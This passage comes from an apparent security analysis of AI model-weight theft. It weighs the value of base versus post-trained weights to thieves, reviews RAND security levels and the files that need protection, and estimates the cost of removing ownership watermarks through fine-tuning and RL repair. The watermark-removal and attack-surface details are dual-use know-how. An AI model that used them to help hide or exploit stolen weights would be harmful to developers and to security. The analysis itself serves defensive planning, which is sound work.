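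Nearly all of this would be premium. The group can't do the post-training that would turn a base model into a reliable agent, so it could use the base model only for work where it can test many attempts automatically. Running the model is affordable. The largest K2-Horizon model, at 758 gigabytes, needs at least ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $2 per chip-hour, ten chips cost about $175,000 a year.

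The group could also sell the file or demand a ransom. Its gain would then depend on what the weights are worth to a buyer such as a rival laboratory or a state. No public case gives a price. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although RAND had earlier counted at least one leak of a leading model.

### Whether the base is now a lesser target

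The base model is arguably a less valuable target because free alternatives are already good enough for commercial products. The skills that set the best closed models apart, especially in long agentic tasks, come increasingly from post-training. Without it, a base model is of little use to the criminal group, and the chip-poor state would still have to carry out the most expensive stage.

The opposing case is that the base model is worth more, because post-training is easier to copy from outside. Customers can train on a released model's behaviour, but they can't directly copy the broad knowledge it acquired in pretraining, and small distilled models recall facts poorly. A good base also stays useful longer than any one finished version. OpenAI reportedly built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base, so a thief who took it in 2024 would have had the starting point for several generations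 of reasoning models. In the experiments described earlier, better bases generally gained more from the same RL. Mid-training also gives the base some agent skills.

A thief could also train the post-trained weights further. But a thief who wants a model specialized in a different task might prefer the base model, because RL can narrow the range of approaches a model tries, as it did in Yue and colleagues' experiment.

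The disagreement depends mostly on whether outsiders can copy the post-training. If a model has been released and good distilled copies exist, the base could account for most of its value, provided that no open base is close to it. For an unreleased model trained with a great deal of RL, post-training could add several times the value of the base. A thief who could take either would normally take the finished model in both cases, since the file is about the same size and contains most of what the base offers. The base is worth less to the thief by anywhere from almost nothing to most of the finished model's value.

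### Which files to protect

A less valuable file can still need strong protection if it is easier to steal. In the R = 100 example without substitutes, the base is worth $100 million to a thief and the finished model $210 million. If the base is stored on a research system that attackers are twice as likely to breach, the expected losses are almost equal.

Checkpoints from late in an RL run deserve the same protection as the final one, because they already have most of the final model's ability. Specialist models that a developer trains and later merges are also valuable, since a thief who wants only the coding ability could take just the coding model. RL also creates more places to steal weights from, because the machines that generate rollouts need up-to-date copies.

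RAND's framework has five security levels, matched to increasingly capable attackers. Level 2 already requires developers to keep weights on servers and off laptops. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and most insiders, and levels 4 and 5 are for attacks by states. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that both companies are at or just below level 3. Anthropic objects that RAND assessed it without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic's August risk report excludes state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws from the scope of its current safeguards. If the *Financial Times* report is right, the chip-poor state is the most worrying of the three thieves, because it has much to gain from finished weights and current defences are least likely to stop it.

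Training methods are harder to secure than weights because people can remember them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend dividing knowledge among employees so that no one knows everything. They single out post-training methods as a risk because a small team could apply them to a free base model. They also describe these methods as usually cheap to apply, which is true of fine-tuning but not of a large RL run. A thief who knows how the developer ran its RL but lacks the tasks, graders and compute still has to pay most of the cost.

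Neither RAND study covers tasks and graders in much depth. The 2024 study excludes training data, partly because developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. The 2026 study covers methods and code but excludes raw datasets. An exclusive RL environment is purchased data, but it also contains a good deal of know-how, and the vendor may hold another copy. A developer that protects only its own servers leaves that copy exposed. Tasks and graders deserve the most protection when they teach skills that no open model has, since a rival can buy or download substitutes for the rest.

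### The cost of removing a watermark

An ownership watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's weights to recognise text the model generates. A thief who sells access to a stolen model has a reason to remove the watermark, but one who uses the model in secret usually doesn't need to. Watermarks therefore do little against a state that hides its theft.

The usual way to weaken a watermark is to train the model further on ordinary text. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), 1,000 steps of such training reduced detection of an older watermark to 17–19% of texts, at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts. A new watermark was still detected in 60–66%. Even the older watermark could expose the theft if the owner can collect enough text. Among 100 independent samples, the owner would expect about 17 flags from the stolen model and one from an unmarked model.

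More thorough removal is possible. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024) cites a proof that a sufficiently capable attacker can remove any language-model watermark. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that disrupts a model's hidden identifying signal, then trains the model on clean data to restore its general abilities. But skill at long agent tasks is harder to restore, and the thief may have no suitable data for it.

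Further fine-tuning can damage what RL taught. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with RL on a model with 3 billion weights and found that supervised fine-tuning disrupted more of the model's existing circuits and abilities. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) addresses this by freezing the weights that matter most to RL skills. A thief could also freeze those weights, but that would preserve any part of the watermark stored in them.

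More RL can repair some of the damage. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025), it restored up to 99% of the performance that one model had lost on unfamiliar problems during fine-tuning, and up to 85% for another. A thief would need tasks and compute for this. Suppose that the removal itself costs 1, that repair needs the full set of tasks, and that the thief must repeat some fraction f of the RL:

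cost of removal = 1 + D + f × R

| | R = 4 | R = 100 | R = 567 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium with no substitute | 14 | 110 | 577 |
| Premium left after repeating 10% of the RL | 3 | 89 | 509 |
| Premium left after repeating half of the RL | 1 | 49 | 283 |

The values of f are guesses, since none of these studies tried to remove a watermark from a frontier agent model. On these numbers, a watermark removes most of the premium when RL is cheap but leaves much of it when RL is expensive. At R = 100, removing the watermark costs at least 21, so if distillation gives equal ability for 15, the thief would do better to distil into an unmarked base. But using the stolen model as the teacher could carry the watermark over, because a model trained on watermarked text can learn to produce a fainter version of the pattern.

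The developer also has to decide when to add the mark. *OpenStamp* (2026) found that every watermark it tested weakened under further fine-tuning, so a mark in the base model may fade during the developer's own post-training. Adding the mark afterwards can impair the abilities that fine-tuning gave the model, as *WAPITI* (2024) found when it taught a fine-tuned model to produce watermarked text. A developer that marks the finished model should therefore repeat its tests on long agent tasks before release. It would also need a separate mark in the base model to recognise a thief who stole the base and post-trained it independently.
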